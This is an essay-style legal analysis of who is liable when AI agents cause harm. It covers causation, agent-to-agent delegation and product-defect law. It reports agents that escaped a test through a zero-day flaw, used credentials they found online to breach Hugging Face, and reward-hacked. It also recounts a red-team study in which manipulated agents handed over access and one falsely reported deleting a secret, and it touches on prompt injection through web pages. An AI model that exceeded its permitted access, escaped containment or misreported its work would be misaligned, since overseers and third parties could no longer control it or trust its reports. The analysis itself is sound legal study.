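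Some American courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by awarding damages for a lost chance, which in the second case would give each victim 30 per cent of the loss. But Herbosch notes that they do this mainly in medical malpractice cases. He suggests either extending the approach to AI or requiring developers and deployers to disprove causation. That requirement would also give them a reason to keep good logs.

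Experts can rerun an agent with the missing safeguard in place, which they can't do with a patient or a burglar. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, expects experiments to fill some gaps in the evidence. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it ran its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. However, the developer usually holds the model, and results vary from run to run.

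If the developer should have kept records and didn't, an English court may read the remaining evidence in the victim's favour. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where a shipping company had never measured the noise that a sailor blamed for his deafness.

English courts relax the but-for test in two other situations. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and no one could prove scientifically whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might lead a court to do something similar. That may be optimistic, because English judges have kept *Fairchild* within narrow limits, and proof is not scientifically impossible if an expert can rerun the agent. Courts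 can also hold a party liable for materially contributing to harm that several wrongdoers caused together. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. This rule would help a victim whose files leaked because both a developer and a deployer made mistakes.

### The rules on later acts

When deciding legal cause, American courts rely heavily on the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of case law. The Restatements do not bind courts, but many states have adopted parts of them. Section 442 of the Second Restatement (1965) lists six considerations for deciding whether a later event is a superseding cause. The table applies these considerations to the Hugging Face breach.

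| Consideration | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Did the later event cause a different kind of harm from the one the carelessness threatened? | Probably not, since intrusion is the obvious danger of badly contained hacking tests |
| Does it look extraordinary in hindsight? | Disputed: agents had escaped in May and June, but hundreds had not attacked another company together |
| Did it operate independently of the situation the defendant created? | No, the agents were working on OpenAI's tasks |
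| Was it the act of a third person? | No, because an agent is not a person |
| Did that person commit a wrong for which the victim could sue them? | No |
| How culpable was that person? | There is no such person |

Under sections 443 to 447, a defendant usually stays liable if the later act was a normal result of the danger the defendant created, such as a frightened bystander's reaction, or if someone else was careless in an unsurprising way. Under section 448, someone else's intentional wrong or crime usually ends the defendant's liability, unless the defendant should have realized that its carelessness might give someone the opportunity to commit such an act and that they might take it.

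Section 449 is the most useful to victims of AI agents. If a defendant was careless because someone else was likely to act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. California's Supreme Court relied on this rule in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court upheld the verdict against the station, which had not asked anyone to drive dangerously but had rewarded people for arriving first. A developer whose training rewards agents for passing tests by whatever means is in a similar position if it should have known what they might do to pass.

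The Third Restatement replaces most of this with one limit. Under section 29, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful, much like the rule in the first *Wagon Mound* case. Section 34 applies the same limit when a natural force or an independent act also contributed. For example, a developer that forgets to cap an agent's spending is careless because the agent might run up bills. The missing cap does not make the developer liable if the agent instead publishes patients' records.

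In 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour for training and allegedly went to bed, leaving them unsupervised. Seven of them tried to escape in a yacht and damaged another one. The Home Office argued that it could not be liable for wrongs that other people had chosen to commit. In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords rejected this argument by four votes to one and held that, if the allegations were true, the Home Office had owed the damaged yacht's owners a duty of care.

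Two of the judges stated limits that could matter when an agent escapes. Lord Reid thought that a later human act breaks the chain unless it was "very likely" to happen, as it was with boys on an island full of tempting boats. Even if a developer's agents almost never attack anyone, an attack by at least one of them can be very likely. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking someone, and the developer runs 20,000 of them (OpenAI ran tens of thousands). The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 per cent.

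Lord Diplock confined the duty to people with property nearby that the boys were likely to take or damage while getting away. That limit is harder to apply to software, because an agent on the internet is in effect near every connected computer. Hugging Face still has a fairly good argument that it was nearby, because agents had been using its site since May and it was an obvious place to look for material about AI tests.

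### A third party or a dangerous thing

OpenAI's agents acted a lot like people making their own decisions. They chose Hugging Face themselves, adapted to obstacles, and carried on after writing that they had no permission. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that we normally trace harm no further back than a person's free and deliberate act intended to cause it. If hundreds of human contractors had done the same after OpenAI told them not to, OpenAI would have a respectable argument that the contractors, rather than the company, had caused the damage.

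The argument is much weaker for agents because the rule about deliberate acts shifts liability from a careless person to a more culpable one. The victim can in theory sue a burglar who breaks the chain, but would have nobody to sue if an agent broke it. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) points out that treating an AI system as an intervening agent would let people avoid liability by using AI. A company that wanted to take risks with other people's computers would then be better off using an unpredictable agent than an employee or an ordinary program.

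The wording of the Second Restatement also favours victims. Section 448 concerns crimes by a "third person". An AI agent is not a person, so the nearest comparison is with a fire or an escaped animal. Someone who carelessly starts a fire usually remains liable when it spreads in a foreseeable way, even if its path is complicated. Having forbidden the conduct doesn't help a developer much, because the prohibition suggests that the developer thought the conduct was possible.

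The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warned in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems may "reward hack", pursuing an outcome in a way their developers did not intend. It also raised the possibility of liability gaps. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the paper, causation may be hard to establish even when someone is potentially liable. The Commission meant to start a discussion and proposed no reforms.

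The Taskforce is more confident. Its legal statement of 7 July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on how autonomous the system was and how closely someone should have supervised it. Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, interprets this to mean that greater autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely, which is the opposite of what the gap argument predicts.

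Mandagere explains that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose acts usually do not break the chain even when they are deliberate. The comparison is imperfect because many of OpenAI's agents recognized the rule they were breaking, whereas a toddler who wanders into traffic does not know the rules. A closer match is the young offenders in *Dorset Yacht*, who knew what they were doing and could be held responsible for it, yet whose choices did not protect the Home Office. It would be odd if the acts of an agent that nobody can sue protected a developer more than the offenders' choices protected the Home Office.

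The classification matters in England because courts there are reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's workmen broke a water main and damaged a house, and squatters later moved in and wrecked it. The Court of Appeal held that the council did not have to pay for the squatters' damage, although squatting was foreseeable. If courts treated agents like squatters, victims would often have to prove more than foreseeability, whereas on the Taskforce's view foreseeability is probably enough.

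The statement does not bind any court, and English courts have decided few cases on AI harms. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that certainty about causation might have to wait for court decisions, though the Gazette reports that he thinks the gap is more theoretical than real. He also mentioned cases where AI causes harm even though it was deployed reasonably. Victims in those cases may get no compensation, but that is because nobody was careless, not because the chain of causation broke.

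### Four versions of one break-in

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payroll company and copies its customers' bank details. Where the chain of causation breaks depends mainly on how the agent came to do it.

If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into other systems, the chain of causation to the developer probably holds if the developer was careless about containment, because such break-ins are the reason containment matters. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil expected Hugging Face to have difficulty proving both carelessness and causation, and called proof of fault the central problem. He was writing in July, before OpenAI published its account of the earlier escapes. If Hugging Face could prove careless containment, it would probably need little extra evidence to prove legal causation.

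A further possible reason comes from a lawsuit by the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which alleges that OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If so, the agents' search for another way to pass was a fairly normal result of the situation OpenAI had created.

The chain might break if the agent had an unintended goal that led to a different kind of harm from the one the developer should have guarded against. For example, the containment might have been weak only in a way that exposed neighbouring test data. If the agent then used an undetectable skill to sabotage a power station, the sabotage might fall outside the risk that made the developer's conduct careless.

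**A user tells the agent to attack.** The user is liable, even if the agent chose the method. The chain to the developer probably breaks if the agent was a general-purpose tool with sensible safeguards. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce compares this developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals misuse knives but is not generally liable for stabbings. The comparison fails if the agent was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable controls, or if the developer could and should have stopped the attack. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can often monitor its users, which a knife manufacturer cannot do. The developer would be in a much weaker position if its monitors had flagged the user's last three attacks and it had left the account open.

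**An outsider hijacks the agent.** An attacker might hide instructions on a web page, which the agent reads and follows while doing a lawful job. The attacker is liable but may be impossible to find, so the payroll company will seek compensation from the deployer or developer. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief took jewellery. The decorator had to pay because he should have guarded against theft. Hidden instructions are a well-known danger, so the chain probably holds if the deployer gave an agent sensitive passwords and let it read untrusted pages without protection. It probably breaks if the deployer was careless about something else, or if the attacker used a method that the usual protections would not have stopped.

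**The agent exploits a flaw in another firm's software.** A flaw in software that another firm sold to the payroll company probably doesn't break the chain to the developer, because the flaw existed before the agent attacked and so isn't a later act. The chain is particularly likely to hold if the developer trained the agent to find such flaws. The software firm may also be liable if it knew of the flaw and carelessly left it unfixed, since the reason to fix flaws is to prevent attacks. It probably isn't liable for a flaw that no reasonable firm would have found. Weil notes that OpenAI's agents escaped through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

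The payroll company may itself have been careless, for instance by ignoring a security update. Pinsent Masons notes that in England this can reduce the company's damages but not eliminate them. California has a similar rule. If the company lost $1 million and a court found it 20 per cent responsible, it could still recover $800,000.

Blame may also shift between a model's developer and the business that built a product on it. The Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, according to Freshfields. A victim could then have a claim only against a small deployer that cannot pay. Blame is even harder to divide when one agent passes the work to another.

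### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it could cover OpenAI, a company that adapts OpenAI's model and a shop that uses the adapted model. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a simple spam filter as well as an agent.

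These defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of another person or entity. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

The ban and the exceptions could conflict. A developer plainly cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent decided to act. It can probably argue that no reasonable test would have revealed such behaviour, because that is evidence about foreseeability. It can also argue that an outsider hijacked the agent. It is less clear whether a developer can argue that the agent's conduct was so extraordinary that it was a superseding cause. The most natural reading is that autonomy alone cannot break the chain but unforeseeable conduct still might. If courts read the law this way, a developer whose agent had a well-hidden goal could still make its best argument.

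The history of the bill supports this reading. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The bill's author, Maggy Krell, said it would ensure that a legal entity is held to account when AI breaks the law, but the final text does not guarantee this.

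AB 316 may change few results for now, because the California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant that had won by blaming an AI system's autonomy. Its main value is probably to stop that defence from developing as agents become more capable. It may also stop juries from assigning part of the fault to an agent, because it preserves evidence about the fault of another "person or entity", and an AI agent is probably neither. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of losses such as pain and distress, so a victim could not recover 40 per cent of those losses if a jury assigned that share of the fault to an agent.

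## When agents pass work to other agents

A developer that cannot blame its own agent may still be able to blame another company, and more companies are involved when agents hire other agents. Suppose a design studio asks its agent to delete old files from an online storage account. The agent hires a data-cleaning firm's agent, which runs on a third company's model. The account contains a link, left by a freelancer, to footage owned by a film archive that the studio has never dealt with. The cleaning agent follows the link and permanently deletes footage worth $1 million.

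### How work passes along the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out how agents should hand over work. In the studio's case, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The studio's agent splits the job into parts: list the old files, decide which to keep and delete the rest.
2. It looks for another agent to do the deleting and compares offers on price, speed and track record.
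3. It sends the cleaning firm's agent instructions and a password.
4. The cleaning agent sends the model the instructions and a list of files. The model returns commands, and the cleaning agent runs them.
5. The cleaning agent reports that it has finished. The studio's agent checks the report, pays and tells the studio.

Instructions can change at the third step. If the studio said "delete our old files" and its agent reworded this as "delete files older than a year", the word "our" would be lost, and the cleaning agent would have no reason to spare the archive's footage. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current agents comply with almost any request that does not trigger a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous.

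Limits on access can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. The studio's agent could supply a password that opens only three folders for an hour, but passing on its own password is easier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6 per cent of organizations ran agents on shared access keys. When several agents use one key, the storage company's records may not show which agent deleted a file.

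Records are hardest to keep when the chain crosses between companies. The cleaning firm knows whose model it used but may not want its customers to know its suppliers. Each company keeps logs in its own format, and Otsuka and colleagues found no common standard. Only 24.4 per cent of the organizations in the survey said they could fully see what their agents communicated to one another. The report at the fifth step may also be false, in which case the studio's agent will pay for the work and pass the error on.

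### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents with different owners share a workplace. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had almost unrestricted control of its own virtual computer and could use email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often by posing as strangers with no authority over them.

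One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it and later added invented holidays with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server when the document listed them as banned. Without being asked, Ash sent the link to Jarvis, an agent set up for a different owner, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis too.

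Another researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in their original channel, but not in a new private channel, where it deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access. Ash also reported that it had deleted a secret when it had only reset its email program, and its owner found the message still in the mailbox. An agent that relied on such a report would be acting on false information.

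Contact between agents sometimes made them safer. An agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was using the same trick on both of them, and they agreed to be more careful. In another test, an agent refused to publish a disguised message designed to take over any agent that read it.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The software was buggy, and humans prompted most of what the agents did. In one of the more striking results, two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days, but they used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would cost very little.

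Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault when an agent destroys its owner's email set-up at a stranger's request. They list the stranger, the agent, the owner, the developers of the agent software and the company that supplied the model, but leave the question open. But most of the damage began with a person who deliberately manipulated an agent. If that person had been a real attacker, the victim would have had someone to blame but might not have been able to find them.

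### Passing on authority and responsibility

Several proposals from 2026 would let an agent pass on no more authority than it has. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) would give each agent a mandate that records its purpose, powers and duration, and whether the agent may delegate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditions, such as using only data held in the European Union, and a limit on the number of handovers. It mainly restricts which resources an agent can reach, because listing everything an agent must not do is harder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that names a human owner and expires. In its example, Alice authorizes an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

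A password that opened only the studio's own folders would probably have saved the footage. These schemes are less useful against an agent that gets access by unintended means. For example, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with credentials they found online, which nobody had delegated to them. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that a valid credential shows who is acting, but not whether the agent is doing what its owner wants.

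Other proposals try to settle who is responsible for the result. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that whoever receives an offer or instruction is free to refuse it. On this view, the cleaning agent is responsible for running the model's commands because it did not have to run them, and its owner has "the ultimate responsibility". This would give the archive an obvious defendant, but it understates the responsibility of the model's developer, because negligence law can hold both a supplier and its customer liable. Burgess also thinks users take on much of the risk when they accept a tool's terms and conditions. That may settle a dispute between the studio and the cleaning firm, but the archive never agreed to any terms.

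*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formula. Let α₁ be the fraction of a decision that passes to the first agent, α₂ the fraction of this that passes to the second, and so on. The share of responsibility for agent *j* is

wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

and the last agent's share is the product of all the fractions. If the studio passes 0.9 of the decision to its agent, which passes on 0.8 of that to the cleaning agent, which passes on half to the model, the shares are 0.18, 0.36 and 0.36.

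The paper claims that the shares always add up to one, but these add up to 0.90 because the formula leaves out the 0.10 that the studio kept. Counting the studio as well would easily correct this. A more serious problem is that an agent that passes on the whole decision gets a share of zero, so a firm could reduce its responsibility by supervising less. A court would more likely treat the lack of supervision as carelessness and increase the firm's share.

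### Who pays for the footage

Suppose a court finds that all three companies were careless, that their carelessness caused the loss, and that the law allows compensation for it. The court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the cleaning firm because it let its agent delete files permanently without a check. The model's developer gets 30 per cent because it knew that the model often followed links out of its assigned folders and did not warn customers. The studio gets 20 per cent because it let its agent give away a password to the whole account.

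Under joint and several liability, the archive can collect the full $1 million from any one of the three companies. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. If the developer paid everything, it could claim $500,000 from the cleaning firm and $200,000 from the studio. Under several liability, each company owes the archive only its own share.

The two rules give the same result if all three can pay, but different results if the cleaning firm is bankrupt. The table is based on the assumption that, under joint and several liability, the developer and the studio divide the bankrupt firm's share in proportion to their own fault, as California courts have done with insolvent defendants.

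| Who bears the loss | Share of fault | All can pay | Firm cannot pay, joint and several liability | Firm cannot pay, several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning firm | 50% | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Model's developer | 30% | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Studio | 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Film archive | 0% | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |

The archive's position therefore depends on where it sues. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, and English courts normally apply it to wrongdoers who cause the same damage. Florida abolished it for most negligence claims in 2006. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant with more than 50 per cent of the responsibility, and none of the three defendants here has that much.

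Joint and several liability can be harsh on the studio, which pays twice its share here. If the developer had been careful and owed nothing, the studio would pay the whole $1 million. But the archive had no say in who handled its footage, and the studio could have insisted on an insured firm. The rule gives companies a reason to check whom their agents hire, which seems worth some unfairness between the companies.

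### When nobody can find the firm

A cleaning firm that has disappeared can hurt the archive's claim more than a bankrupt one, because its records disappear too. Without the firm's logs, the archive may be unable to prove whose model produced the commands, so it could also lose its claim against the developer. It could still collect all its damages from the studio under joint and several liability, but under several liability it would get only the studio's share, perhaps $200,000.

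Where a jury can assign fault to a company that is not in court, several liability also gives the remaining companies a reason to blame the missing one. If the studio and the developer persuaded the jury that the cleaning firm was 80 per cent at fault, with nobody from the firm there to disagree, the archive would receive $200,000 instead of $500,000.

Some agents may have no identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an agent built from open-source code by contributors around the world. They propose letting courts seize such agents, as courts do with ships, and giving each agent an "address", such as an entry in a register, through which others can hold it to account.

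Registration would help if owners also had to provide insurance or a deposit. Seizing the agent's software would be worth much less than seizing a ship, because copies could keep running elsewhere. Owners who want to hide won't register voluntarily, so the pressure to register would have to come from those who hire agents. The studio might already be careless if it let its agent give a password to an agent with no identifiable owner. Legislators could make this explicit by holding the hirer liable for the missing owner's share.

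### A new gap or a more expensive case

A civil claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Invoices, emails and the storage company's records might be enough to show that the studio hired the cleaning firm and that the firm's agent deleted the footage. Otsuka and colleagues therefore overstate the legal problem when they conclude that systems of many agents will remain "fundamentally unaccountable" until every handover carries cryptographic proof of who authorized it.

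Courts have also helped claimants who could not tell which of several defendants had hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove the shot was not his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened. The archive could argue that companies whose agents handled its footage should have to do the same. But *Summers* applies only if every defendant was careless, and courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* far beyond hospitals.

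The cost of proof can still leave victims unpaid. Suppose tracing the chain costs $150,000 in expert and legal fees, and the archive has an even chance of winning. If its claim is for $1 million, it can expect $500,000 on average, so it makes sense to sue. With the same odds, a photographer who lost files worth $50,000 would spend $150,000 for an average return of $25,000. Long chains could therefore create a liability gap for small losses even when somebody was clearly careless.

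Delegation can also leave a gap that better records would not close. Suppose the studio's agent tells the cleaning agent that everything has a backup, meaning the studio's own files, and the cleaning agent interprets this as including the footage. If all three companies had tested their systems properly and set sensible limits, perhaps none was careless. There would then be no fault to divide, so joint and several liability would not help the archive. Such cases should become rarer as companies learn how agents misunderstand one another, because reasonable care will then include guarding against those misunderstandings.

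The archive probably can't rely on vicarious liability either, though it could have if a careless employee of the cleaning firm had deleted the footage. This difference comes from replacing an employee with an agent, and it would exist even if the studio had hired the firm directly.

Agents can also pass work to people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for errands, such as bringing a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona. Unlike an agent, a person who carelessly damages something on such an errand can be sued, but they may have little money and may not know who is behind the request.

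Responsibility is much easier to assign when one company controls all the agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI ran them all. Hugging Face would not need to show which agent took which password, or divide the fault among them, because OpenAI would bear all of it. Hugging Face would still have to prove a legal wrong, and it might remain hard to say which OpenAI employees deserved blame.

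A company could deliberately complicate liability by placing its agents in separate subsidiaries with few assets. Courts rarely make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts merely because it owns the subsidiary, so a victim would have to show that the parent itself was careless, for example in designing or supervising the agents.

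## Whether an unintended learned goal is a product defect

A victim who cannot prove carelessness may still have a product liability claim, but only if the product was defective. It is far from obvious that a goal learned in training counts as a defect.

Suppose a travel company uses an agent to rebook customers' flights. In training, the agent acquired the goal of keeping copies of itself running, which nobody intended or noticed. To make room for a copy, it breaks into the home computer of a woman who has never dealt with the travel company or the developer, and wipes her family photographs. Producers are generally liable only for defects that existed when the product left their control. That rule shouldn't defeat her claim, because the agent already had the goal at release, just as a new ladder can have a crack that takes a year to give way.

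### A model that departs from its specification

The standard example of a manufacturing defect is the one bottle in a batch that explodes. The bottler is liable even if it took every possible care. The teacher could argue that the agent has the same kind of defect. Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and no developer intends its agent to copy itself onto strangers' computers.

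The developer would reply that no copy of the model came out worse than the others, because every copy is the same. It could add that its design was a training process, which ran as planned.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court described a product as having a manufacturing defect if it differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other supposedly identical units. A model that violates its specification meets the first test even if all its copies are identical. But read literally, that test would turn most bad designs into manufacturing defects, since no carmaker intends its cars to roll over. Courts will probably want a specification precise enough to measure the product against. An instruction to be helpful is too vague for that, but a ban on using other people's passwords may be precise enough.

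Her argument would be stronger if she could trace the goal to one unlucky training run. Training has random elements, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. If a developer ran a recipe ten times and only one of the models had the goal, that model would be much like the exploding bottle, except that the developer sold many copies of it. But the largest runs are too expensive to repeat often, so there is usually no model without the goal to compare it with.

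Herbosch's argument that inadequate training data is a manufacturing defect could also cover mistaken rewards. OpenAI arguably made a production error, much like setting a machine incorrectly, when its training rewarded an agent for copying software it was supposed to recreate. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, might make this argument easier. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill refers to the "development or process used to produce" a system, whereas traditional law refers to manufacturing.

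### A safer design

In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The American Law Institute adopted this rule in its 1998 Restatement on product liability, and Congress.wiki's copy of the AI LEAD Act has a similar one. Nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that reliably has only the goals its developer intended, so the teacher can't name a training method that would have saved her photographs.

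She may not need to, because an alternative design can limit what the agent does without changing its training. An agent that rebooks flights needs access to airlines' websites but not to home computers. If a list of permitted sites would have blocked the break-in at little cost, that list is her alternative design, and she need not explain the agent's goal. OpenAI's comparison of its models with and without ChatGPT's usual software and instructions suggests that changes outside training can make a large difference.

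This approach works less well for agents with broader jobs, such as open-ended research, which requires visiting sites that nobody could list beforehand. And if the travel company built the software around the model, the developer can argue that the missing restriction was a flaw in the travel company's product.

Courts usually weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Suppose the agent handles 10 million bookings a year and saves $5 on each, for a total of $50 million. Its break-ins harm 20 people a year at $100,000 each, for a total of $2 million, so its benefits far exceed its harms. But if a list of permitted sites would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 15 of the break-ins, it would avoid $1.5 million in losses, and the design without it is probably defective. If no such restriction were feasible, all 20 victims could go uncompensated, even though the agent had a goal that nobody wanted.

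In California, *Barker* also shifts the burden of proof. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If experts cannot say whether a safer training method was feasible, that uncertainty counts against the teacher under the Restatement's rule but may count against the developer under *Barker*.

The AI LEAD Act would excuse victims from showing an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define that term, according to Leake Andersson. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn has the same exception (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). The Restatement illustrates the idea with an exploding cigar, which is dangerous and has almost no use. A useful booking agent doesn't fit that description, but a model that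 its developer knew to be hostile might.

Courts can sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, as when the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive. The AI LEAD Act would also allow this. Such an inference could help a great deal with hidden goals. Neither side may be able to find the goal inside the network, but a booking agent that breaks into a home computer has clearly gone wrong.

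### Warnings and consumer expectations

The developer might have warned the travel company that the agent could act outside its instructions, but that would not have protected the teacher, who never saw the warning and could not have acted on it. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court allowed bystanders to bring strict liability claims, partly because they have no chance to inspect a product before it hurts them. Under the Restatement, a safer design is also preferable to a warning when the design is feasible.

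A missing warning could still support her claim if the travel company would have restricted the agent had it known of the danger. But the warning would have to be fairly specific, because a travel company would learn very little about what to switch off from a statement that models may acquire unintended goals.

The consumer expectations test suits the teacher better. Under it, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and she doesn't have to show an alternative design. Few people expect software that rebooks flights to break into computers. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), however, California's Supreme Court reserved the test for cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. The developer would say that neural networks are too technical for the test. The teacher could reply that she is complaining about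 a break-in, which jurors understand.

Publicity could weaken the test. Anthropic's warnings to investors, which CBS News reported, probably don't change what the public expects, but years of news about rogue agents might. Consumers could then expect so little of agents that dangerous ones would pass the test.

### One test in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does not use the three American categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to what "the public at large" is entitled to expect. The change probably matters little, because the final directive's preamble still bases an objective standard on the public at large. Bad news about agents doesn't automatically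 lower that standard, because it concerns what people are *entitled* to expect.

Software counts as a product, including, according to the preamble, software that customers use over the internet. Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The teacher's agent acquired its goal before release, so she would rely on the general test. The provision on learning matters more for agents that change as they store memories. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold manufacturers responsible for what a learning machine does, but the EU has taken the opposite view, at least on liability.

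The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Courts must presume one if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The second presumption significantly helps victims in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact and not merely think it probable. The developer can rebut these presumptions, or argue that science at the time could not have revealed the defect.

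### Whether a chance of misalignment is enough

If the agent deleted its records, nobody may be able to show that it had an unintended goal. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice suggests that a victim does not always have to prove that the particular product was faulty. In 2005, the manufacturer Guidant found that a seal in some of its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early. Surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two German patients, and the old devices were destroyed before any expert examined them.

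In *Boston Scientific v AOK* (2015), health insurers sought the cost of operations on patients with heart devices. The court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a judge may classify any one of them as defective without proof that it has the flaw. It stressed that people who depend on heart devices are especially vulnerable and entitled to a particularly high level of safety.

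The ruling adds little for copies of a single model, because if investigators find an unintended goal in one copy, every unmodified copy has it, whereas some of the suspect pacemakers may have been sound. The ruling could matter more for a family of separately trained models. Suppose 1 in 20 models trained by a certain method acquires a dangerous goal, and no test can reveal which. A victim could argue that every model trained by that method is defective because each carries the risk.

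This would stretch the ruling quite far. The new directive's preamble applies the idea to products from the same production series as one already proven defective, and gives life-sustaining medical devices as its example. Separately trained models may not belong to the same series. An agent that sets insulin doses might need to be as safe as a pacemaker, but one that rebooks flights probably doesn't.

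A court would also have to decide what level of risk is normal. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), the High Court in London rejected claims over metal hip implants because the patients had not proved that the implants were materially more likely to fail early than the alternatives. A court might find nothing abnormal about the booking agent if it compared it with rival agents that were equally likely to be misaligned, but the agent would look defective compared with ordinary booking software, which does not invent break-ins. The comparison with ordinary software seems fairer to strangers, who did not choose the risks of agents. But it could make almost every capable agent defective, which would be close to strict liability for selling one.

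Even if a chance of misalignment makes a model defective, that chance is not itself damage. The insurers in *Boston Scientific* had a claim because replacing a pacemaker requires surgery, which the court treated as personal injury. A travel company that switches off a suspect agent suffers a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The ruling might therefore help the teacher, but it would not make a developer liable merely for selling a model that might be misaligned.

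### Product or service in the United States

American plaintiffs must first show that an agent is a product. The Restatement, as Mukherjee and Chang quote it, refers to "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Courts can extend this to things that people buy and use in a similar way, but not to services. If the agent is a service, the teacher would generally have to prove negligence.

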